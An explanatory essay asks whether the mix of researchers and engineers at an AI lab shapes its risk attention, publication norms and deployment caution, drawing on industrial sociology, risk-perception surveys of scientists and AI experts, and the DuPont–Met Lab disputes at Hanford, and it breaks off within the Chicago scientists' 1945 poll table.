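# Does the balance of researchers and engineers shape an AI lab's safety practice?

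## What the question means and how workforce balance could matter

AI companies employ researchers, who are trained to find things out, and engineers, who are trained to build things and keep them running. The mix differs between companies and shifts over time. A lab that starts as a small research group may, a few years later, have a product, paying customers and far more engineers than researchers. The question is whether that shift changes how the lab handles the harm its work could do.

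Industrial firms have had scientists and engineers work side by side for more than a century, and sociologists were studying the arrangement closely by the 1950s. No published study appears to measure how the mix of the two affects safety. The evidence is indirect and comes from the sociology of industrial scientists, some surveys, and the histories of particular organisations, from the wartime plutonium works at Hanford to AI companies.

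### Researchers, engineers and the balance between them

A researcher is someone whose main job is to produce new knowledge, often with a doctorate and a reputation outside the firm. An engineer's main job is to design, build, scale up or run systems that must work. Thomas Allen, who studied how information moves through research and development organisations, drew the line by what each group turns out. Pinelli, in *The Information-Seeking Habits and Practices of Engineers*, a review for NASA, summarises Allen's account. Both groups consume a great deal of information. Scientists turn it into more information, which the next scientist can use as it stands. Engineers turn it into a physical change in the world, and the documents they write along the way are a by-product, often incomplete without someone to explain them. (Software blurs this, since code is both the product and a text.)

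Workforce balance means the relative numbers, status and authority of researchers and engineers. A group can have more of one and less of another. In a lab with 900 engineers and 100 researchers, for example, the head of research can still block any release if no system ships without their signature. A person has status when colleagues defer to their judgement, whether or not they have formal authority. According to the textbook section *Goals of Engineers Versus Scientists*, influence in an engineering-oriented organisation comes mostly from a person's position in management, while in a science-oriented one it comes from their reputation among scientists elsewhere. A famous researcher may therefore have great influence in one lab and very little in another with the same staff.

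Authority is also divided within a company. *Professional Pluralism in an Industrial Organization* describes large technology firms as having many "managements", one for each specialty, which compete for limited resources. A count of employees does not show which management is winning. At some AI companies, outsiders cannot even count researchers and engineers separately, because they share a job title.

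### The three outcomes

Safety practice is what an organisation does about possible harm from its work, and it has at least three parts.

Risk attention is how early and how seriously staff look for ways their work could do harm. A toy designer shows it by asking, while the toy is still a sketch, whether a small child could swallow the wheels. Publication norms are the written and unwritten rules on what staff may publish, when, and who approves it. For example, a hospital chemist may need the department head's signature before sending a paper to a journal. Deployment caution is the willingness to delay, limit or cancel a product's release because it might cause harm. A restaurant shows it by keeping a new dish off the menu until the kitchen has traced every allergen.

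A firm can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might search hard for hazards but publish nothing about them and release the product anyway. Publication norms are harder to judge, because more openness is not always safer. Publishing a method lets outsiders find its faults, but it also lets them copy the method with those faults.

### Four routes from the mix of staff to safety

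The balance between researchers and engineers could affect these outcomes in several ways, and each would leave different traces.

One possibility is that researchers and engineers notice different hazards. Researchers tend to ask why a system behaves as it does, and may stay interested in an odd result even if it breaks nothing. Engineers see what happens when thousands of people use a system at once, or use it wrongly. If this is right, dated records such as memos, bug reports and draft papers should show one group consistently raising certain kinds of hazard first, and a change in the mix should change which hazards come to light. But people mostly notice what is in front of them, so an engineer who moves to a research team may start to spot what researchers spot. In that case, the difference would come from people's assignments rather than their training. Surveys of what each group believes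 about risk help only in part, because they don't show which hazards each group finds.

Outside reputation is a second way the balance could matter. Researchers who want to be hired or admired elsewhere need published work, whereas people outside the company may never see an engineer's best work. So we would expect researchers to push for looser publication rules, and firms to grant them when researchers are hard to recruit but tighten them once researchers lose numbers or standing. We would then expect departures. The effect on safety is less clear, because concern for reputation can make people careful about putting their names to shoddy work, but it also rewards them for publishing first.

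Workforce balance could also matter because some employees can quit or protest more easily than others. Objecting to a release is less risky for someone with three job offers than for someone whose visa or unvested shares depend on staying. If outside offers are what matter, protests would be most common among people with the best job prospects, whatever their title, and would become rarer when hiring slows. Managers would also give way more often to staff they cannot replace. But each person can use quitting as pressure only once, and a lab whose most worried employees leave has fewer worried employees the following year. In that case, the change in the workforce mix is a result of the dispute, not its cause.

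Release authority, the power to decide whether a product ships, is the route that can be tested most cleanly. If it is what matters, moving the final decision from a research director to a product manager should change how cautiously the lab deploys, even if nobody joins or leaves. Hiring 500 engineers should change little if the same person still makes that decision. The relevant evidence is in sign-off rules and accounts of who overruled whom. Release authority could also make the other three routes irrelevant in practice, because a product with a hazard that someone noticed, wrote up and protested about still ships if the person making the final decision is unmoved.

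### What sociologists found about scientists in industry

All four routes assume that researchers and engineers want different things, or at least are in different positions. The classic case for that assumption begins with the American sociologist Robert Merton, who argued from the late 1930s that scientists learn a distinctive ethos in training. Under this ethos, they should judge claims by impersonal criteria, share their findings freely, seek no improper reward, and stay sceptical of everyone's results, including their own. Later writers added a norm of independence, the freedom to choose one's own problems.

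William Kornhauser applied this to company laboratories in *Scientists in Industry* (1962). *Young Scientists and Their Work*, Merrick's 1975 doctoral thesis reviewing the debate, quotes his central point: "Professional science favors contributions to knowledge rather than to profits". In Kornhauser's account, industry wants research that serves current operations and leads to products, and it wants executives to coordinate that research with the rest of the business. Scientists want autonomy, and they object to secrecy because it conflicts with what they learned about open communication and denies them the recognition that publication brings. Kornhauser thought the conflict could be eased, since some scientists come to tolerate secrecy, some firms have fairly liberal publication policies, and firms work to win their employees' loyalty, but he expected some of it to remain.

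He attributed the competing loyalties to engineers as well as scientists, because engineers also had obligations to their profession. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* likewise describes management control as a source of conflict with both groups. This matters for the protest route because staff may still protest in a lab full of engineers.

The terms "cosmopolitan" and "local", from the same period, became the usual shorthand. A cosmopolitan looks to the wider profession for approval and a career, and has little loyalty to the employer. A local looks to the employer for approval and a career. Merton coined the terms for types of community leader, and the sociologist Alvin Gouldner applied them to organisations in the late 1950s. Textbooks have treated researchers as cosmopolitans and engineers as locals.

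R. R. Ritti's study of engineers in industry gives that reading some support. According to Pinelli, Ritti found that engineers' goals closely matched the company's goals of meeting schedules, developing products that would succeed in the market, and helping the firm expand. Engineers and scientists both wanted to advance, but engineers expected to do so within the organisation, and scientists by building a reputation outside it. Scientists with doctorates valued publishing and professional autonomy, the goals that engineers with bachelor's degrees valued least.

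The scientists and engineers in that last comparison differ in years of education as well as occupation, so it can't isolate the effect of occupation. Allen thought education might be the most important difference, and the gap could be much smaller in a firm whose engineers also hold doctorates. Ritti's findings also don't show that engineers are careless. Engineers who care about schedules have a reason to resist delay, but if they want the product to succeed, they also have a reason to fear a public failure.

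Glaser (1963) disputed the idea that cosmopolitans and locals are two kinds of people, concluding that the same person could be both. He reanalysed questionnaires that all 332 research staff of a large government medical research organisation had answered in 1952. He called staff highly motivated if they gave the utmost importance both to freedom to carry out their own ideas and to contributing to basic knowledge; 56 percent did. The share who spent 21 hours or more a week on their own research was 15 percentage points higher among the highly motivated, as one would expect of cosmopolitans. But they worked longer weeks rather than taking those hours from their other duties, and they were less inclined than their colleagues to hand chores to someone else. More of them also felt a strong sense of belonging to the organisation.

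Glaser acknowledged that his measures were crude and that he was suggesting relationships, not testing them. He argued that the two loyalties fit together because this employer shared science's goal of basic research. Where a company wanted products, he expected the familiar split. The highly motivated staff in his data already worried that applied research might become a second goal, and he predicted that if it did, some of them would become plain cosmopolitans. If he was right, a lab that moves from research to products could lose its researchers' loyalty even if its mix of researchers and engineers stayed the same.

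Patterson, in *Cosmopolitan-Local*, reached a similar view by re-examining the concept, and treated the two orientations as independent dimensions, so a person's score on one does not predict their score on the other. More recently, Bignon and Szajnfarber (2015), in *Technical Professionals' Identities in the R&D Context*, interviewed 25 scientists and engineers at a NASA centre and found overlapping work identities that did not divide by occupation. People with different identities also responded differently to incentives.

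Other critics doubted that the clash of values existed. Merrick thought that Kornhauser and the writers around him had relied more on impressions than on evidence. She described an unpublished study by Norman Ellis of about 400 scientists and engineers in universities, government and industry, which found that industrial scientists had much more in common with industrial engineers than either group had with its counterpart in universities. Merrick herself collected questionnaires from 357 final-year doctoral students in physics and chemistry, and later interviewed 40 who had been in industrial jobs for about a year. Those 40 had accepted commercial aims without strain. The students who went on to academic careers had been no more attached to the scientific ethos than those who left academia.

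This weakens any simple version of the argument, because if a doctorate does not instil a separate set of values, hiring more people with doctorates will not bring those values into a company. But forty people is a small sample, and people one year into a job are perhaps unlikely to be in conflict with their employer yet.

The largest dataset comes from *Conflicting Logics?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2013), which analysed a 2003 United States survey of 5,018 scientists with doctorates, 36 percent of them in industry and the rest in universities. The survey defined basic research as pursuing knowledge "primarily for its own sake", applied research as pursuing knowledge to meet a recognised need, and development as using such knowledge to produce materials or devices. The two groups differed widely on some measures. About 70 percent of the academics mainly did basic research, compared with 6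 percent of the industrial scientists. Half of the industrial scientists had applied for a patent in the previous five years, compared with 16 percent of the academics.

On other measures, the gap was narrower than the older literature would suggest. In industry, 62 percent of scientists had published at least one refereed article in five years, compared with 92 percent in universities. Just over half of the industrial scientists were "very satisfied" with their independence, compared with 78 percent of academics. When Sauermann and Stephan compared statistically similar people, all in applied research and ten years past the doctorate, the difference in the likelihood of publishing at all was no longer statistically significant, although the academics still published more papers. *Conflicting Logics?* concludes that the picture of two conflicting worlds "tends to overstate differences" between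 them and to ignore the variety inside each.

The most relevant comparison for the balance of researchers and engineers is within industry. Scientists in development were clearly less likely to have published than those in applied research, though all held doctorates, but they were not generally less satisfied with their independence. These results fit the reputation route in one respect, because how much staff publish varies with the kind of work their company assigns. Sauermann and Stephan also found that among people no more than three years past the doctorate, 74 percent of those in universities rated independence very important, against 60 percent in industry, so people seem to sort themselves between employers early on. However, the survey was taken at a single point in time, and Sauermann and Stephan warn against reading its associations as causes. It covered life and physical scientists,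 so it applies to software engineers only by analogy, and it did not measure safety.

### Confounding

Even if a lab kept perfect records, the many confounders at AI companies would still be a problem. A confounder is a third factor that changes along with workforce balance and could itself explain a change in safety practice.

An imaginary lab has 80 researchers and 40 engineers. In its first year it plans eight releases and delays four of them for extra safety tests. The next year it launches a popular product and hires 200 engineers to keep it running. Two rivals respond to the demand with competing products, and investors put in a large sum and expect a return. The year after that, the lab again plans eight releases but delays only one.

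A critic blames the engineers, who now outnumber the researchers three to one. But a lab with the old staff might also have stopped delaying once a month's wait could hand customers to a rival. Or the investors may have asked for a firm schedule. The problem can be put as a sum:

change in caution = effect of staff mix + effect of competition + effect of investors + everything else

The lab's history gives the total on the left, a fall from four delays to one, but none of the terms on the right, and many combinations of those terms give the same total. A second lab helps only if its circumstances changed in a different pattern. If it also launched, hired, faced rivals and raised money in the same year, it adds almost no information.

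The factors may also act through one another. Perhaps investors wanted products, the lab hired engineers to make them, and the engineers' priorities then prevailed in arguments about release dates. The staff mix would then be a real cause, but one that resulted from investor pressure, and restoring the old ratio while that pressure continued might achieve little. A decline in caution can also change the staff mix, because managers who have already decided to ship faster will hire engineers who can do it.

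Timing can help narrow the possible explanations. If the delays stopped in March and the engineers arrived in September, the engineers did not stop them. Minutes or testimony showing who argued for what also help, as do cases in which one factor changed while the others did not. Bell Labs belonged to a telephone monopoly, which largely removes competition as an explanation, though monopolies face pressures of their own. Surveying researchers and engineers with the same questions avoids part of the difficulty, because it compares people instead of companies. But people also choose their occupations, and those who worry most about risk may have chosen differently from the start.

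## What surveys show about how the two groups judge risk

Researchers and engineers might answer survey questions about risk differently because of their training or because of their employers. If training makes engineers less worried, hiring more of them would make a lab's staff less worried on average. If working for a company makes people less worried, it would affect the company's researchers too, and the balance between the two groups would matter less. Surveys about nuclear waste and toxic chemicals help to separate these explanations, and a few surveys of AI experts are also relevant.

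### Nuclear waste

*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report for Sandia National Laboratories by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes a postal survey of a random sample of American Association for the Advancement of Science members in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear sites. Those sampled worked in physics, chemistry, geology, biology, medicine or engineering. About two thirds of them, 1,011 people, replied.

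The scientists and engineers rated the risk at four stages, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently, on a scale from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk). Their average for each stage was close to 3, or "some risk". The general public, surveyed by telephone, saw more risk, with averages between 2.1 and 2.3. The scientists and engineers disagreed widely among themselves. On permanent storage, 25 percent saw extreme risk or a lot of risk, while 43 percent saw slight risk or none.

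*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared answers by field, apparently using the same 1,011 replies. Life scientists saw the greatest risks from nuclear energy and waste. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, and wanted stricter environmental management. Engineers answered more like physicists and chemists than like life scientists.

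The split was between people who study living things and people who study or build physical systems. This differs from a split between researchers and engineers, since physicists and chemists are researchers too. Biologists may worry more about radiation because they know more about what it does to organisms, which would fit the idea that people notice the hazards they encounter in their work. However, engineers who join a general scientific society may be more like scientists than other engineers are, which would hide some of the difference between engineers and scientists.

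Risk judgments also differed by employer, whatever the person's field. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private research laboratories. These differences were statistically significant, but even a modest difference can be significant in a sample of a thousand people. People may also have chosen employers whose views they already shared.

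### Toxicologists in companies, universities and government

Surveys of toxicologists are better at isolating the employer's effect, because everyone in them belongs to roughly the same discipline. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and found what they called an "affiliation bias", in which toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and in Britain in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). Just under a third of the Canadian toxicology society's members replied, and just over a third of the British society's.

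Respondents in all three surveys were asked whether they agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| Country | Replies | Industry | Universities | Government | Gap between universities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 | 27 points |
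| Canada | 150 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 | 16 points |
| Britain | 312 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 | 10 points |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in all three countries, but the size of the gap varied a lot. The British sample had roughly 116 people from industry and 82 from universities, so a 10-point gap there could be due to chance. The consistent direction across the three countries is less likely to be due to chance.

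Some of the evidence is consistent with the view that industry toxicologists trust animal tests until a test threatens a product. When Slovic and colleagues asked Canadians whether animals' reactions to chemicals are a reliable guide to humans' reactions in general, 68 percent of those in industry and 72 percent of those in universities agreed. The gap was wide only when the question mentioned a finding of cancer. In Britain, industry toxicologists were more confident than academics about animal tests in general, by 52 percent to 37, but less confident once a test had found cancer.

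But British government toxicologists showed a similar drop, from 50 percent to 35, and they had no products to defend. There is also a technical reason to discount results from animal studies, since some chemicals cause cancer in animals only at very high doses. Slovic and colleagues found that 86 percent of the British respondents thought animal studies overestimated human risk for this kind of reason. People who assess chemicals for a living, in industry or government, may simply think of this problem more often.

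The British ratings of particular hazards are also hard to explain by loyalty to an employer alone. Academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals. The gap was just as wide for alcohol and suntanning, which most of the industry toxicologists had no commercial reason to defend. Gender probably explains some of the gap. Women gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards, and they made up 38 percent of university respondents but only 23 percent of industry respondents. Slovic and colleagues concluded that employer effects exist but that their causes need further research.

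Together, the nuclear and chemical surveys give more evidence that views of risk differ by employer than that they differ between researchers and engineers. If AI is similar, a researcher who moves from a university to a company might judge risk more like the company's engineers than like former colleagues, either because the job changes people's views or because people with those views take the job.

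### AI experts

The same pattern seems at first to hold in AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The 111 people who replied, about 10 percent, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to five of them.

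| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

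Safety researchers differ sharply from the other two groups on whether the risks are overstated. This is hardly surprising, since people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to go into safety research. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a single Cambridge fellowship programme, which funded the survey.

The groups were very small. Field reports that 66.3 percent of respondents were academics, 16.3 percent worked in industry and 9.3 percent were safety researchers. Out of 111 people, that would be about 74, 18 and 10. However, the percentages fit a total of 86 much better, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, so some respondents probably skipped the question about their work. The average answers suggest that two of the groups were slightly smaller still. The safety researchers' average was 1.57, and a group of ten or fewer people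 giving whole-number answers can only have that average if it has seven members. By the same reasoning, the other averages fit 14 people in industry and 55 academics.

The gap of 0.30 between industry and academics on whether risks are overstated could easily be due to chance. With groups of 14 and 55, and given how much individual answers varied, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.36. The gap of 1.70 between academics and safety researchers is much too large to attribute to chance, even with only seven safety researchers.

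The survey also can't separate engineers from researchers. Its career question had one option for industry, "Industry engineer or researcher in AI/ML/related field", so a scientist publishing papers at a company and an engineer maintaining its servers would have chosen the same option. Field sometimes calls this group engineers and writes that people who see AI as an uncontrollable agent were less likely to work in engineering roles, but answers to the career question can't establish this.

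The industry respondents were not consistently less worried, either. They were less likely than both the academics and the safety researchers to say that safety work wastes time. They were also slightly more doubtful than the academics that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. These differences are as uncertain as the others, but they show that someone can think talk of catastrophe is exaggerated and still value safety work. An engineer may take "safety work" to mean testing a system until it stops failing.

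Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and concern may lead people to read about safety rather than the other way round. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, three of them warnings about technology. Their views barely changed, though a single passage is a weak test. If familiarity does reduce scepticism, a lab could change its engineers' views by teaching them about safety research, without changing the mix of staff.

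An earlier and larger survey found almost no difference between industry and universities. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated from 0 to 3 how important it was over the next ten years to make sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Academics averaged 2.36 and people in industry 2.38. On preventing critical failures, such as a power outage lasting several days, academics averaged 2.57 and people in industry 2.53. Industry respondents gave somewhat more weight to privacy and surveillance, and somewhat less to the safety of self-driving cars.

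Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups' views on how openly researchers should share their work. Both groups thought researchers should nearly always share a general description of their methods. Support for sharing trained models averaged 3.05 among people in industry and 3.54 among academics, on a scale from 0 to 5. Fifty-nine percent of all respondents wanted institutions to discuss possible harms before publishing risky work.

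These results fit the idea that people who do similar work think alike wherever they do it, because nearly everyone in the sample was a publishing researcher. But Zhang and colleagues counted respondents who worked in both a university and a company in both groups, which would shrink any difference. They also warn that the sample may under-represent industry researchers who focus on products. Their questions were about AI in general, while the toxicologists' gap was widest on a question about how to treat a worrying test result. A closer equivalent for AI would be to ask whether such a result should delay a release.

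AI has also changed enormously since 2019, and views have probably changed with it.

### From beliefs to company practice

Even if the small gap in Field's survey were real, and came entirely from engineers, it would not change a lab's average opinion much. Suppose a lab's 100 staff answer like Field's academics, who averaged 3.27 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Replacing half of them with people who answer like the industry group would raise the average to 3.42. Replacing just ten of the original staff with safety researchers instead would lower it to 3.10, so on these figures the number of safety staff would matter more than the balance of researchers and engineers.

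In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 selected experts whether companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt 50 safety practices, and 51 of them replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). Of the three groups compared here, people who worked at such companies were the most supportive, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. However, a lab does not set its policy by averaging its employees' opinions.

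This does not show that AI companies in general employ more cautious people than universities do. Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their expertise in safety and governance, so those from companies were probably not typical of company staff. They recorded where people worked but not whether they were researchers or engineers. Some of the 50 practices came from what the companies were already doing, and Schuett and colleagues suggested that companies use the list to look for practices they had yet to adopt. Ninety-eight percent of respondents wanted outside auditors to examine the companies' models, but the companies' leaders decided whether that happened.

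Employees who disagree with those leaders can refuse to take part or leave. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on weapons that choose targets and fire on them without human involvement. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Eleven percent said they would resign or threaten to over surveillance tools, and 2 percent said so for military logistics software. The decisions were hypothetical, and fewer people might resign over a real one.

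## DuPont engineers and Chicago physicists at Hanford

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, gives some evidence of how researchers and engineers act on risk, beyond what people say about it in surveys. From late 1942 the two groups worked on the same dangerous plant and argued over its design.

The researchers worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, under the physicist Arthur Compton. The engineers came from DuPont, a chemical company. Together they planned Hanford, a site in the desert of Washington State where DuPont built and ran three reactors to make plutonium for bombs. Each reactor was a huge stack of graphite and uranium. When uranium atoms split, they released particles called neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. Some of the neutrons turned uranium into plutonium instead.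 Operators controlled the reaction by sliding in rods that absorbed neutrons.

DuPont took the job reluctantly. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an agreement between the company and the government, DuPont stressed its "complete inexperience" in the field and accepted only when the government insisted. The plant was to produce about a pound of plutonium a day, but researchers had until then made about four millionths of a pound in total.

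### Disputes over the design

DuPont sent Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer who had managed the development of nylon, to work with the physicists. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) uses Greenewalt's diary to reconstruct what he and the physicists argued about.

The physicists planned a pilot reactor that would run for about a month and cool for a week or two before operators dismantled it to recover the uranium. It would be too radioactive to approach, so a remotely operated saw would cut away the copper jacket and a crane with suction cups would lift the graphite blocks onto a moving belt while the operators watched through a periscope. Staff would work in rotation to limit each person's exposure. Greenewalt noted that the physicists intended a trade-off "between uranium danger and rapidity of construction".

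DuPont's managers were alarmed that the pilot reactor would contain as much radioactivity as 100 kilograms of radium, far more than the world's supply, and that the plan relied on a complicated, untested routine. Two of the company's senior engineers doubted that anyone could build the larger production reactor that was to follow. The physicists had planned about seven feet of concrete shielding against the radiation, but they were more willing than DuPont to improvise.

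The two sides also disagreed about where to put the pilot reactor. The physicists wanted it in the Argonne forest, near Chicago, where they could use it for research as well. Greenewalt refused, because the reactor would run at about 1,000 kilowatts and he feared sabotage or a catastrophic release of radiation. DuPont built it at Clinton, Tennessee, instead. John Wheeler, a physicist at the Met Lab, had calculated that if the control rods came all the way out, the uranium could vaporise and spread lethal radioactivity over a five-mile radius, too large an area for the army to evacuate. In this case, a researcher identified the hazard and an engineer insisted on changing the plan because of it.

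The group planning the pilot reactor threatened to resign over the move. Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, the head of the Met Lab's theory group, also threatened to resign in a related dispute. Wigner thought that his team should guide every stage of the work, and that DuPont had too many other businesses to do it well. But these physicists were not asking for more caution. In *Alvin M. Weinberg's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Weinberg, then Wigner's assistant, recalled that Wigner thought DuPont was moving too slowly and feared that Germany could have a bomb by Christmas 1944. If the threats over the pilot reactor had worked, the reactor would have been built near Chicago.

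Profession probably does not explain all of this. Wigner had trained in chemical engineering, and Johnston attributes the clashes largely to the cultures of the two institutions. DuPont also had reasons for care that might have made a company of physicists in the same position just as careful. After the First World War, critics had called it a "merchant of death" for profiting from munitions, so the company took a fee of one dollar for Hanford. In the same museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1986)*, Wheeler remembered finding an executive dictating notes on the previous day's events, because DuPont expected an endless investigation if the project failed.

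Later accounts may also overstate the friction. In *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, from the same collection, the DuPont chemist said it came mainly from young scientists who had just finished their doctorates.

By September 1943, both sides had described the dangers in writing. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which drew on Chicago's research, describes what could happen if the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and every safety device failed. The water would start to boil within three seconds, and a steam explosion or burning uranium could then release a cloud of radioactive smoke. The memorandum warns that no precautions could guarantee safety, so the government chose a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the operating area.

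### Staffing the plant

Hanford's technical department had 1,009 people, including 275 engineers and 78 scientists. Half of the physics section came from the Met Lab, but DuPont struggled to recruit more physicists. Samuel Allison, the Met Lab's director, explained why in a March 1944 letter that Johnston quotes. The physicists regarded the process as their own discovery and thought working under DuPont would lower their standing. They saw no famous physicists in senior positions at Hanford, and they expected a job there to hurt their chances of a university post. Allison offered to lend physicists to DuPont instead.

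This fits the idea that researchers care about their reputation outside the organisation. It also means the physicists, not only DuPont, shaped the mix of staff at Hanford.

### Xenon poisoning

The first large reactor started up on 26 September 1944. It ran well for some hours, then lost power, and by the next evening it had shut itself down.

A chain reaction continues only if each generation of neutrons is at least as large as the one before. Physicists call the ratio between them *k*:

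*k* = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the previous generation

If *k* falls below 1, the reaction dies out. Water, aluminium and impurities absorb neutrons, so the designers had few to spare. Babcock put the total excess at about 2 percent, or a *k* of 1.02.

When uranium atoms split, they leave behind lighter elements, including a radioactive form of iodine that has little effect on the reaction. Over several hours the iodine decays into xenon-135, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Physicists measure a nucleus's tendency to capture neutrons in barns. The highest value then known was about 50,000 barns, according to Babcock, and xenon-135's turned out to be about 3.5 million.

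As xenon built up, the operators pulled the control rods further out to compensate. Once the rods were fully out, the operators could do nothing more, and the reaction stopped. With the reactor off, no new iodine formed. The existing xenon decayed over several more hours, the reaction restarted, and the cycle began again.

Some of those present blamed a water leak or impurities in the river water. Wheeler, who had moved to Hanford that summer, reasoned from the timing. He explained in the museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)* that a harmless substance had to be turning into one that absorbed neutrons, and that each had to last for several hours. He searched a chart of radioactive materials for a matching pair and settled on iodine and xenon. Fermi, who had built the first working reactor, in Chicago, did his own calculations and agreed.

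The Chicago design had called for 1,500 fuel channels in a roughly cylindrical arrangement, but DuPont had filled in the corners, bringing the total to 2,004. According to *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004), uranium in the extra channels raised *k* enough to overcome the xenon, and power held steady once about 1,950 channels were in use. The operators removed the first batch of fuel on Christmas Day. Babcock thought that without the extra channels, the reactor would probably have made no more than 100 grams of plutonium a day at first, instead of the planned 250.

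### Who deserves the credit

The popular version has a single hero, George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant at DuPont. *The Control Room*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reproduces a comic poem in which Graves roars for "stuff to spare" because the physicists, or "longhairs", may have made a mistake.

Graves said there was "some mythology" in this. In *George Graves's Interview*, also from the museum, he recalled that Chicago's own revised calculations had required extra channels, and that he and Greenewalt had insisted on keeping a 10 percent safety margin on top. Wheeler nevertheless gave Graves the real credit. He said Graves kept a book of everything that might go wrong and checked each week what people were doing about it. Wheeler, who had been writing memoranda on whether the by-products of splitting uranium could poison the reaction, had supplied some of the entries.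 In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, recorded in 1996, he said Graves had enlarged the reactor because of their conversations.

Babcock's account is less dramatic. He and Wheeler had gone to Tennessee to look for signs of poisoning in the pilot reactor, but its instruments were too poorly calibrated to show any. One Saturday, just before the reactor's shield blocks were due to leave the factory, he and Graves took their case for the change to DuPont's manufacturing managers. Babcock argued mostly that small losses kept adding up, from things like extra holes for instruments and more aluminium than planned. The managers were only half convinced, but agreed after learning the change would take about a week.

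Other accounts differ. Bankoff credits the extra channels to Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work, and says a one-third margin was normal practice in chemical engineering. Weinberg recalled that the physicists "didn't make a big fuss" about the channels, but *Xenon Poisoning*, a short history of the episode, reports that some complained of excessive caution.

These accounts date from 20 to 60 years after the event, but the 1943 memorandum helps decide between them. It warned that by-products might "poison" the reactor when the plan still had 1,500 channels. This supports the version where Wheeler and others in Chicago identified the type of danger, and Graves and his DuPont colleagues turned the warning into spare capacity. None of them predicted xenon, but a margin can work without a correct prediction, which is also why reliability engineers in telephony used margins. Someone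 still has to persuade the people who will pay for the margin.

The episode made DuPont's engineers more eager for research. In 1950, while they were designing new reactors for a plant at Savannah River, C. W. J. Wende learned of an unexplained effect in a research reactor at Argonne, the Met Lab's successor. Argonne's director, the physicist Walter Zinn, replied that the effect was probably understood and would not occur in DuPont's equipment. According to Johnston, Wende kept pressing for more analysis, noting that a small effect in Tennessee had gone unstudied before it became a large one at Hanford.

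### The Franck Report and the Chicago poll

Xenon threatened the plant's output rather than anyone's safety, and the extra channels helped supply plutonium for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Someone can be very cautious about failure and not at all cautious about use, or the reverse. Caution about failure is concern that a system will not work as intended, while caution about use is concern about what people will do with a system that works perfectly.

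In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven Met Lab scientists led by the physicist James Franck sent the government a report on how to use the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

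The Franck Report also said that if an agreement was impossible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, so that rivals would start later and be less certain that it worked. Officials disliked the report so much that they permanently inked out parts of every copy.

The following month Farrington Daniels, a senior figure at the Met Lab, polled its scientists for Compton. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports the choices of 150 people.

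| Option, shortened | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
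| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

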